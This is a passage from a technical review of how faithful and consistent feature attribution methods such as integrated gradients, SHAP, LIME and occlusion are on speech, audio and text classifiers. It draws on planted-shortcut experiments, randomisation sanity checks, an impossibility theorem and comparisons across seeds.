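| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

Occlusion did much better than the other methods overall and was the best method for nine of the 14 machines. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours occlusion, since both work by hiding parts of the spectrogram and measuring the change in output. The result therefore doesn't show that occlusion is more faithful in general. The order of Grad-CAM and IG is also uncertain because it depends on the type of average. The overall figures give extra weight to high correlations, while a plain average over the machines puts IG ahead, at 0.49 against 0.44.

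The off-distribution objection is especially serious here because the model is designed to detect unusual sounds. A fan recording with no energy below 1,600 Hz is very unusual, so its anomaly score may change even if the model relied little on that band in the original recording. Retraining the model without the band would avoid this but, as with ROAR, would mean testing a different model. According to the paper's overview, the researchers retrained the model for each missing band. The description of the correlation test mentions only masking, so it isn't clear which they did.

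The results with retraining still help us understand the task. On the development machines, removing the lowest band reduced the area under the detection curve from 73.5% to 63.0%, while removing the highest band raised it to 76.8%. On a separate set of machines, removing the highest band lowered it from 72% to 69%. An attribution that highlights high frequencies could therefore be faithful to the model even when those frequencies make its decisions worse.

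### Checking poultry recordings with four models

AGRI-Fidelity, a test that Madabushi and colleagues designed for poultry recordings, combines removal with agreement between models. Four classifiers of different designs process the same recording, and IG produces a map for each. The test keeps the highest-scoring cells of each map and counts how many maps share each cell. It then shifts each map in time by a different random amount, wrapping the end around to the start, and counts again.

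A short cough loses its alignment when the maps shift, but a steady hum doesn't. The test measures this with a false discovery rate:

FDR = (average number of shared cells after shifting + 1) / (number of shared cells before shifting + 1)

If all four maps mark the same 5% of the recording, the chance that four shifted maps overlap at a given moment is 0.05⁴. Dividing by the original share of 0.05 gives an FDR of about 0.05³, or 0.000125. For a hum that fills the recording, the FDR is 1. The reliability score is 1 minus the FDR. A separate fidelity score measures how much removing the highlighted cells lowers a model's confidence.

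Madabushi and colleagues added high-frequency noise to every recording of sick birds in one dataset, which gave the classifiers an easy shortcut. They then compared four methods that produce audible explanations, including CoughLIME, a version of LIME for coughs.

| Method | Fidelity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| audioLIME | 0.916 | 0.399 |
| LMAC-TD | 0.913 | 0.429 |
| Listen to Interpret | 0.560 | 0.350 |
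| CoughLIME | 0.150 | 0.672 |

audioLIME and LMAC-TD had the highest fidelity and CoughLIME the highest reliability. The reliability scores varied a great deal between recordings, with standard deviations of 0.33 to 0.40, so the differences among the other three methods mean little. CoughLIME's combination of scores suggests that it tended to highlight short sounds that the classifier didn't need. Its high reliability is therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

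The FDR did better as a detector of the shortcut. It stayed close to 1 for 81 of the 121 recordings with added noise and 19 of the 139 without it, so 81% of its warnings were correct, but it missed a third of the noisy recordings. Madabushi and colleagues point out that a brief shortcut, such as a click from the microphone, would pass as a real sign of disease. A real sign could also be mistaken for a shortcut, because a bird that wheezes throughout a recording would produce a steady pattern much like a fan's.

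## How often do attributions find what a model really uses?

Some researchers alter the training data so that a model has to use particular words or pixels, then check whether attribution methods find them. This tests attributions more directly than removal tests do. For speech, researchers have mostly used recordings where they know when a sound occurred or which parts are fake. These recordings give weaker evidence, because a model may not use the parts a person would expect.

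### Planting a shortcut in text

Bastings and colleagues, whose planted shortcuts exposed the difference between gradient length and the dot product, proceed as follows:

1. Add new tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that occur nowhere in the original texts.
2. Copy some texts at random, insert the new tokens at random positions and set each label according to the tokens, whatever the text says. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
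3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut.

In the simplest version, "#0" indicates one label and "#1" the other. In the "token in context" version, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, the order in which both tokens appear determines the label. For the two-token versions, the researchers also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that no single token predicts the label.

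The models trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts right, while those trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Nothing else in these texts predicts the label, so the first group must be using the planted tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method ranks first, or in the top two if the shortcut has two tokens. The table summarises nine tests, which pair each of the three shortcuts with each of three datasets: short film reviews, IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

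| Method and setting | BERT: average | BERT: lowest | LSTM: average | LSTM: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Gradient, average of its entries | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| IG, mask baseline (BERT) or unknown-word baseline (LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
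| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Gradient length was nearly perfect for BERT. For the LSTM, it scored close to 0.5 on every two-token shortcut, the score for finding one of the two tokens each time. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers add to a running vector instead of replacing it.

Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT, but revealing its weakness on the LSTM required testing more than one type of shortcut. It found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but scored only 0.35 on IMDB reviews when the shortcut needed a second token for context.

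For BERT, IG with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests, whether it used 100 or 1,000 points. This is probably because BERT rescales the embedding before its first layer. If IG shrinks the whole embedding towards zero, the rescaling undoes the change, so the gradient keeps the same direction along the path and using more points doesn't change the ranking.

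Other settings also affected the scores. With the mask baseline, computing IG from probabilities instead of logits lowered its precision for BERT from 0.69 to 0.28 or less on the simplest shortcut in the toxicity data. On IMDB reviews with an ordered pair, LIME scored 0.44 with 100 variants and 0.71 with 3,000.

LIME came second on both models, so it looks like the safest choice when nobody has tested the methods on a similar model. Small differences in the table mean little, though, because each result comes from a single trained model. The planted tokens were also new to the vocabulary and perfectly reliable, while real shortcuts often involve existing tokens and are less reliable.

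Even if a map has perfect precision and marks both tokens of an ordered pair, it doesn't show that their order decides the label. The developer would still have to swap the tokens to find that out.

### When only "a" and "the" matter

Zhou and colleagues go further and make the original evidence useless. They keep each text's label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add a clue that depends on the new label. Without the clue, a model's expected accuracy can't exceed the larger of r and 1 − r. If r is 0.5, that limit is 50%, so a model with 97% accuracy must be using the clue.

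They randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. An LSTM with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, but the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, barely more than the 7.9% they would have received if attention were spread evenly over all words. The articles' share of attention averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs.

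As in Jain and Wallace's models, the LSTM may have carried information from the clue to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. This would explain the low attention weights, but it would not make them more useful for finding the words that mattered.

Another dataset had informative articles in only one half of each review. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average and the uninformative ones received 12.6%, so someone reading the heatmap could not have told them apart.

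Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on photographs of birds, with clues such as a watermark. A model can choose the negative label because it finds no watermark, so a correct attribution may highlight an empty corner. They therefore counted attribution to any place where the clue could have appeared as correct. SHAP did best, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution in these regions, which covered 40% of the image. The methods often found a watermark more easily when it was present than when the model relied on its absence. This weakness could matter in speech, where a missing pause can change the meaning.

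They recommend testing the chosen method before using it to explain the real model, by training another model that has to use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. This takes little compute for a small classifier but is usually impractical for a large language model.

Fine-tuning on invented facts is more practical. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) teaches language models facts absent from their earlier training, so the documents that state them are the only possible source. It uses these facts to test methods that trace an answer to training documents, a different task from scoring the words of a prompt. In one example, a standard method ranked the right document 582nd out of 1,000 because it averaged over the whole text, and the evidence was in only a few tokens. The same approach would work for prompts. If a long prompt states an invented fact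 once and the model repeats it, that sentence has to be the source, and an attribution should rank it first.

### Finding a phoneme

In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) tested LIME on a system that transcribes phonemes. They used recordings of the same sentence from all 630 speakers in TIMIT, a collection in which linguists have marked where each phoneme begins and ends.

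For each phoneme in the output, they silenced random segments of the recording and noted whether the phoneme was still there. LIME then scored the segments. They compared three versions:

- Plain LIME silences segments anywhere in the recording, using the linguists' boundaries.
- LIME-WS uses the same boundaries but silences only segments within a short window, which slides along the recording.
- LIME-TS also uses the window but cuts the recording into equal segments of 70 milliseconds.

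The table shows the share of phonemes for which the marked segment was among the highest-scoring segments, with results for random rankings in brackets.

| | Plain LIME | LIME-WS | LIME-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top segment | 0.40 (0.00) | 0.49 (0.03) | 0.86 (0.03) |
| Top three | 0.62 (0.06) | 0.76 (0.09) | 0.96 (0.12) |
| Top five | 0.67 (0.13) | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.97 (0.16) |

The window helps because it concentrates the silences where they can affect the phoneme. The further rise from 0.76 to 0.96 is harder to interpret because the scoring rule also changed. Each phoneme has exactly one correct segment when the linguists' boundaries are used, but with equal segments, nearly 40% of phonemes overlap more than one, usually two, and finding any of them counts as a success.

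Suppose a phoneme lasts from 100 to 150 milliseconds. The segments from 70 to 140 and from 140 to 210 milliseconds both count as correct, although together they are almost three times as long as the phoneme. The second segment contains only the last 10 milliseconds of the phoneme, so a method that responded to the next sound would still get credit.

Random rankings gained only 0.03 from the change, so luck alone cannot explain the improvement. But the rule also counts near misses as successes, and LIME probably produces many more of them than random rankings do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes high scores easier to get. A fair comparison would score both versions by how much of the highlighted time falls inside the phoneme.

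A more basic problem with using the linguists' boundaries as the right answer is that they mark where the speaker made the sound, while the recogniser may have got its evidence elsewhere. A "d" changes the beginning of the vowel after it, and the recogniser also has a language model that predicts phonemes from their neighbours. If the recogniser identified a "d" entirely from the next vowel, a faithful explanation would highlight the vowel, and the test would count it as an error.

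LIME-WS put the right segment in its top three for 77% of phonemes spoken by men and 72% of those spoken by women. Wu and colleagues explain the gap by the recogniser's training data, 70% of which came from men. If they are right, the test partly measures the recogniser, and a low score does not necessarily reflect a flaw in LIME.

*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) uses the known times of sound events in the same way. It explicitly assumes that the useful information lies only within the event and that every part of the event is important. It also acknowledges that the right answer may differ between models.

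Planting a shortcut avoids some of this uncertainty. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) adds a spurious sound event to recordings and then silences everything an explanation marks as unimportant. Six audio-language models describe the remaining excerpts, and a text model condenses the descriptions for each class into five concepts. People then don't have to listen to every excerpt, but the concepts can't reflect what the classifier uses more faithfully than the excerpts do.

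### Finding what makes a recording fake

A deepfake detector's decisions are hard to explain by ear because people often cannot hear what is wrong with a fake. In *A Data-Driven Diffusion-based Approach for Audio Deepfake Explanations*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) identify what is wrong by comparing a real recording with a copy resynthesised by a vocoder, a program that turns a spectrogram into sound. The speaker, words and timing stay the same, so any difference comes from the vocoder.

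They smooth both spectrograms and calculate the relative difference in each cell:

difference = |fake − real| / |real|

The 5% of cells with the largest differences form the "ground truth" mask. The study then tested DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and AttnLRP on a detector that takes waveforms. An inverse Fourier transform in front of the detector made it possible to get scores by time and frequency. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP approximate Shapley values using the network's gradients or activations, while AttnLRP is the version of LRP for transformers.

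They also trained two diffusion models to predict the correct mask by gradually removing noise. One received the detector's internal activations and the other only the fake spectrogram. F1 measures overlap with the correct mask, from 0 to 100. The other columns give the percentage of recordings that the detector still classified as fake when only the highlighted cells came from the fake recording and the rest came from the real one.

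| Method | F1, VocV4 | F1, LibriSeVoc | Still fake, VocV4 | Still fake, LibriSeVoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4 | 3 |
| GradientSHAP | 7.3 | 5.8 | 8 | 12 |
| AttnLRP | 8.3 | 4.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Diffusion with the detector's activations | 45.7 | 49.7 | 31 | 10 |
| Diffusion with the spectrogram only | 55.3 | 49.3 | – | – |

A method that marks a random 5% of cells has an expected F1 of 5. The three attribution methods therefore score close to chance, even though the researchers chose AttnLRP's settings to match the masks as well as possible. In one example, two vocoders left very different traces in the same recording, but each method produced nearly the same map for both fakes. Grinberg and colleagues suggest the methods were highlighting the speech itself.

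This is a serious warning for anyone using these maps to locate tampering. It is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful to the detector, because the mask marks where the vocoder changed the sound most, and the detector may rely on smaller changes elsewhere. The diffusion model given no information about the detector got the highest F1 on VocV4, so a high F1 does not prove that a map is faithful.

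Grinberg and colleagues argue that the detector must use the marked regions, since its activations are enough to predict them. But activations can contain information that the detector's later layers ignore. Splicing real and fake sound is a better test of faithfulness. On that test, the diffusion model was far ahead on VocV4, but GradientSHAP was slightly ahead on LibriSeVoc.

*What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, compared explanations along the time axis only, and included a test on partly fake recordings. The methods disagreed with one another. Patterns found in a few recordings also did not always hold in large datasets, so one or two convincing examples are poor evidence of what a detector generally does.

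### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues designed checks that work without a known right answer. To pass, an attribution only has to change when the model changes completely. Guided Backpropagation failed the check that replaces the model's weights with random ones.

In the version with random labels, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. Its plain gradient maps differed substantially from those of a normal network. But Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and the maps from IG and gradient times input still showed the digit's shape.

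Binder, Weber and colleagues object to using the weight test to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Several of them helped develop LRP, which scores poorly on the test. They show that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two unrelated noisy maps have almost no structural similarity. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they may score well partly because they are noisy.

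Their second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a photograph, the network's output cannot depend on the grass, however random the top layers are. A faithful map should then leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer may barely affect the output.

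Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than gradients and IG in tests that hid parts of images. This result is not conclusive, because removal tests have their own biases. The second objection is also much weaker when every layer is random, and Guided Backpropagation failed even then. The weight test seems most useful for ruling methods out, since a map that changes when the weights are randomized may still be wrong.

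The result also depends on how the scores are compared, since IG fails if one takes their absolute values and passes if one keeps their signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results could also depend on how the new random weights were drawn. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object. Whether a map highlights the right object is closer to what a user wants to know than whether the map changes when the weights are randomized.

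In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested four BERT-type models on four datasets. In each trained classifier, they randomised only the small top layers that turn BERT's output into a label, then compared the top-scoring 25% of tokens before and after. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one, which would be about 14% for two random selections.

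For gradient length, the average overlap was 69%, about the same as between two properly trained copies of a model. For SHAP, it was only 29%, compared with 65% between trained copies. SHAP was therefore clearly sensitive to whether the top layers had learned anything, while gradient length was not.

This fits Binder's argument about φ. The layers below the randomised part had already been fine-tuned on the task, and gradients still pass through them to reach the words. A stricter test would randomise these layers too, which Zafar and colleagues leave for later work.

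They also found that SHAP did much better than random scores in a deletion test on the untrained model, which they report as a failure. But a model with random top layers still computes something, and a faithful method should identify the words that affect it. A good deletion score therefore does not show that a model has learned anything sensible.

Other studies suggest that the outcome depends on the attribution method and on whether it scores tokens or sentences. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), attention-based scores overlapped with those from an untrained model by only 12% to 28%. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences instead of tokens. With SHAP, sentence scores changed more than token scores after randomisation in 10 of 12 cases, but with IG they tended to change less.

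### Can IG tell us what happens if we change the input?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some methods cannot reliably answer this question for nearby inputs. The problem occurs even in models with a single input. In the table, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | IG score | Slope at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
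|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 2x − x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |

For the models x, 2x − x² and 3x − 2x², integrated gradients (IG) gives the input a score of 1 when the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Each model has only one input, so completeness requires that input to receive the whole difference between the output at 1 and the output at 0. Yet a small increase in the input from 1 raises the output of x, barely changes that of 2x − x², and lowers that of 3x − 2x². The score is correct as a comparison with the baseline, but a user can't tell from it whether to raise or lower the input.

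The theorem extends this to many inputs and applies to every method that is complete and linear. "Linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then each input's score depends only on its own function and baseline. IG and SHAP have both properties. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
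- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks with ReLU units can represent these.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near x, such as "rising" and "falling", and knows only the attribution. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity is the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

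specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near x but get the same score. In a simple example, the input x is 1, the baseline is 0 and the neighbourhood runs from 0.9 to 1.1. One model returns its input unchanged. The other rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1.1 at 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1, so its output at 1 is also 1. Both get a score of 1. In general, one can choose any behaviour inside the neighbourhood and then bend the function outside it to give the attribution any chosen value. Linearity allows the same construction for one input among many.

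Networks trained in the usual way, rather than built to fool attribution methods, might have structure that helps these methods, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested some. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and checked how well attributions could predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and IG were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

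Another reply is that IG was not designed for the task the theorem considers. If a model's inputs do not interact, a complete and linear method gives exactly the change in output from replacing one input with its baseline, which can be very useful to know. The theorem concerns slight changes to an input, so it applies to embeddings, amplitudes and spectrogram levels, but not directly to a word that is either present or absent. For example, a frequency band may have a large positive IG score relative to silence even though making it slightly louder would lower the model's output.

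A recent experiment inside language models similarly found that attribution scores tracked the strength of an effect better than its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's activations into many simpler signals. It compared these scores with the effects of steering, which means artificially changing a feature and measuring the output. For a linear classifier that reads these features, SHAP or IG scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the strength of the effects and −0.05 with their direction. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction.

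This is expected from the formula. In a linear model, SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's value minus its average, so the SHAP value has the opposite sign to the weight whenever the feature is below average. The weight's sign is the same for every input and shows whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model more directly, by deciding on the exact question and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. This can take many runs when features interact. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a real joint effect of ten pixels on a fairly smooth model more than 90% of the time, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A handful of runs may be enough to test one frequency band or one word.

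## Does the same method give the same answer twice?

Planting a cue shows whether an attribution is right, but it requires training a special model. Checking whether a method gives the same answer twice is easier because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The main evidence for speech comes from Shen and colleagues, who compared copies of one model that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning.

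### Nine copies of a speech model

They fine-tuned wav2vec2 with nine seeds on three tasks. Two of these, recognising the speaker's gender and identity, used 12,040 recordings of 40 people from Common Voice, a public speech collection. The third, intent classification, involved identifying the action, object and location in a spoken command. They kept the convolutional layers fixed, so every copy's transformer received the same embeddings. Accuracy was 99.9% for gender, 99.0% for speakers and 99.8% for intents.

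They applied plain gradients, IG, LIME and occlusion to each copy. Each method scored three kinds of input: the waveform, the spectrogram (with an inverse transform in front of the model) and the embeddings from the convolutional layers. Silence was the baseline. On waveforms, LIME and occlusion hid 10 milliseconds at a time, because anything finer took too much computation. The researchers then compared the scores unchanged, summed over 20-millisecond frames, or averaged over each word. They also ran LIME and occlusion by hiding whole words.

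Their measure of repeatability, inter-seed agreement (ISA), is the share of top-scoring parts that two copies have in common:

ISA = (1/N) · Σₙ |Aₙ ∩ Bₙ| / |Aₙ|

Here N is the number of recordings, and Aₙ and Bₙ are the highest-scoring 20% of the parts of recording n for the two copies. Nine copies make 36 pairs. Suppose a recording has ten parts:

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
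|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Copy B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

The top 20% is two of the ten parts, 3 and 7 for copy A and 3 and 8 for copy B. The copies share one of their top two, so the agreement is 0.5. If copy B's top two were picked at random, each of copy A's would have a 2 in 10 chance of being among them, so the expected agreement by chance is 0.2. Near-ties can lower the agreement even when the scores are similar. The two rows here have a correlation of 0.94, but their agreement is only 0.5 because parts 7 and 8 swapped places.

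Agreement was mostly low. Without summing or averaging, it stayed below 0.6 for most combinations of method, input and task. IG was generally the most consistent method, but it did not pass 0.5 for most tasks. It did best on the gender task with embeddings as the input, where median agreement was about 0.7, although agreement varied widely between pairs of copies. LIME was usually barely above chance. The choice of method generally mattered more than the choice of input.

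Averaging the scores over each word afterwards did not help. Even for intents, where one would expect the copies to agree on the important word, word averages never passed 0.6. Hiding whole words worked much better, but only for intents, and it worked less well for the location than for the action and the object.

Shen and colleagues suggest that neighbouring slices of sound are so redundant that hiding or changing one has a tiny, noisy effect. An intent usually depends on particular words, so hiding one changes the output in every copy, and the results differ little between copies. Evidence of a speaker's gender or identity is spread over the whole recording, so no single word is decisive. Results for location may have been less consistent because commands contain redundant clues to it.

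This explains why averaging fails for occlusion and LIME, since an average of near-zero effects contains hardly any signal. It is less convincing for gradients and IG, because averaging over a word should partly cancel random errors in neighbouring samples. So the remaining disagreement probably involves longer stretches of sound.

Agreement above chance is also easy to achieve. A method that marked the loudest fifth of every recording would agree perfectly across copies of the model, because it would ignore the model. IG multiplies the averaged gradient by the input's difference from silence, so loud samples tend to get scores further from zero in every copy. This may explain some of IG's lead on waveforms. Adding a copy with random weights and measuring how much its maps overlap with the others' would help test this.

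### Do equally accurate models use the same evidence?

Low agreement between explanations counts against a method only if the copies rely on the same sounds. Shen and colleagues assume they do, because the copies started from the same pretrained model and gave nearly identical answers. Agreement between the answers, measured by Fleiss' κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for complete agreement), was at least 0.98 on every task. On recordings where at least one copy made a mistake, it was only 0.36 for gender and 0.52 to 0.68 for the other tasks. The gender figure comes from few recordings, since 99.9% accuracy on about 2,400 test recordings means two or three errors per copy.

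However, when models give the same answers, that is weak evidence that they reach them in the same way. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. They then tested the copies on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntax, while the others relied on something close to a list of the words in each sentence. A faithful attribution method should give different maps for these two groups.

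Shen and colleagues cite Atanasova and colleagues in support of their assumption, but Atanasova and colleagues warn that similar predictions do not guarantee similar reasoning. They therefore also compared the models' internal activations, and tested whether two copies had more similar attributions for texts on which their activations were more similar. Shen and colleagues' own explanation also weakens the assumption, because if evidence of gender is spread over the whole recording, two copies can easily learn to use different parts of it.

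Studies of text models have found similar variation. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, fine-tuned 200 copies of the French language model CamemBERT, each with a different random seed, to distinguish news from opinion articles. They explained the copies' decisions with a version of LRP. For the 100 copies closest in accuracy (95.0% to 95.7%), the correlation between maps was 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for another. In one example, three copies all gave the right label, but the maps for two highlighted punctuation and conjunctions, while the map for the third highlighted political nouns such as "government".

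Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, come closest to separating differences between models from faults in the method. They trained copies of a model with different seeds on ten-word sentences in which only the name, "John" or "James", distinguished the classes. The LRP maps highlighted only the name and were almost identical across seeds, so LRP maps do not have to vary with the seed when one word decides the label.

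They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the presence or absence of "John" mattered. For sentences without "John", stability fell to about 0.7. This figure is each map's correlation with the average of the others, which is higher than the correlation between two maps. If every pair of maps has correlation r, a map's correlation with the average of many others is about √r, so 0.7 corresponds to roughly 0.5 between two maps.

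All of these copies had to use the absence of "John", since nothing else predicted the label, but their maps differed. LRP cannot give a score to a missing word, so it spread the relevance over words that did not matter. Maps can therefore disagree even when the models use the same cue. The same problem could occur with a speech model that relies on the absence of a sound.

Zafar and colleagues' comparison of two trained copies also suggests that agreement depends on both the model and the method. The table gives the percentage overlap between the copies' top 25% of tokens, averaged over four datasets.

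| | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 69 | 56 | 77 | 69 |
| IG | 53 | 40 | 74 | 59 |
| SHAP | 65 | 60 | 70 | 63 |

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had the most consistent maps with all three methods, so consistency depends partly on the model. But all three methods were applied to the same two copies of RoBERTa, so the 20-point gap between IG and SHAP must come from the methods. IG was the least consistent of the three for every model except DistilBERT, although it was generally the most consistent for speech.

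These percentages are lower than Shen and colleagues' measure would give, because they divide the number of shared tokens by all the tokens in either set. IG's average overlap of 56% means that the copies shared about 72% of their top tokens. That is well above IG's result for most speech tasks, although tokens are much larger units than slices of sound.

High agreement isn't necessarily a good sign either, since gradient length also agreed well with a copy whose top layers were random. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) compared ten BERT models that differed only in their random initial weights. Their method, ALTI (the basis of ALTI-Logit), gave more consistent maps than gradient methods. However, ALTI leaves out the classifier on top of the transformer, so it cannot give different explanations for different classes.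 Some of its consistency may come from leaving out the classifier, which differs between copies.

*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that a new initialisation changed relevance scores only to a limited extent, though more for longer sentences. Scoring larger units makes results more consistent for text too. In *More Than Words*, the top 25% of sentences in a film review were identical for two copies of BERT in 53% of cases. Sentence scores were also more repeatable than token scores when the researchers calculated them ten times for the same model, so part of the benefit comes from less noisy measurement.

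Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of noise directly in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They gave eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short passages and removed one sentence at a time. Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for their answers and 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences. Repeating the measurement on the same model gave at least 0.91, so random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement. The study compared different models rather than copies of one model with different seeds, and the figure for two closely related versions of Llama was 0.83.

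The gap between answers and reasons comes partly from pooling the questions. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, agreement was 0.50 for the answers and 0.43 for the effects of removing text. Single words were much less consistent than sentences, at 0.17. Average attention weights agreed very well across the open models, at 0.90, but predicted almost nothing about the effects of removing text.

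A similar experiment for speech could separate the two causes:

1. Run LIME several times on one copy, to measure how much of its disagreement comes from its own random sampling.
2. Hide the same sounds in all nine copies and compare the changes in their outputs. If the copies respond alike but their IG maps differ, the problem lies with IG. If the responses differ too, so do the copies.
3. Repeat the comparison with copies trained on recordings in which only a planted sound predicts the label, so that every copy has to use it.

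Occlusion already includes the second step, because its scores are the changes in output. If silencing a word produces different scores in two copies of the model, the copies respond differently to that silence, but they may still process the intact recording in the same way.

### Several methods, one model

Different methods also disagree about the same model. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, IG, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values on 500 texts from each of five datasets. Excluding pairs in which one method is a variant of the other, the average Kendall's τ between their rankings was 0.43 for an LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. On short film reviews, the τ between IG and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the LSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

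A low τ can exaggerate how much two methods disagree, because it counts every pair of words equally. Two methods could agree on the three most important words of a 25-word sentence, in the same order, and rank the other 22 at random. Of the 300 pairs of words, the 69 that include one of the top three would be in the same order. The other 231 would be as likely to agree as to disagree, so they would add nothing to τ on average, and it would be about 0.23. The same agreement on the top three words of a 200-word review would give only 0.03. The value of 0.05 for short reviews is low enough to suggest that IG and DeepLIFT disagreed about the important words as well.

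Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, avoid this by comparing only the top k features, using the same formula as inter-seed agreement. They found that six methods often disagreed across several types of data and model. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often encountered such disagreement in their work. In a separate online study of 24 data scientists, participants described an arbitrary rule for resolving it, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no rule, in 86% of responses.

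When methods disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether any of them is. Occlusion and IG score the complaint example differently, and both are right. Neely and colleagues add that a ranking compresses the model's behaviour so much that several rankings may be equally faithful. Agreement doesn't prove that methods are correct either, because similar methods can make the same mistakes.

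Choosing the answer that most methods agree on would therefore be a mistake. In models that summarise text, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.64 between attention and DeepLIFT, but only 0.10 between attention and LIME. Doing so would mean rejecting LIME's answers here, even though LIME was among the best methods at finding planted shortcuts in text classifiers.

### Harmless changes to the input

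A small change to the input can change the attribution completely, even when the output stays almost the same. Suppose a model returns the larger of two numbers, and the input is (1.00, 0.99). Gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline both give scores of (1, 0). If slight noise changes the input to (0.99, 1.00), the scores become (0, 1), although the output is still 1. The Shapley values move only from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505).

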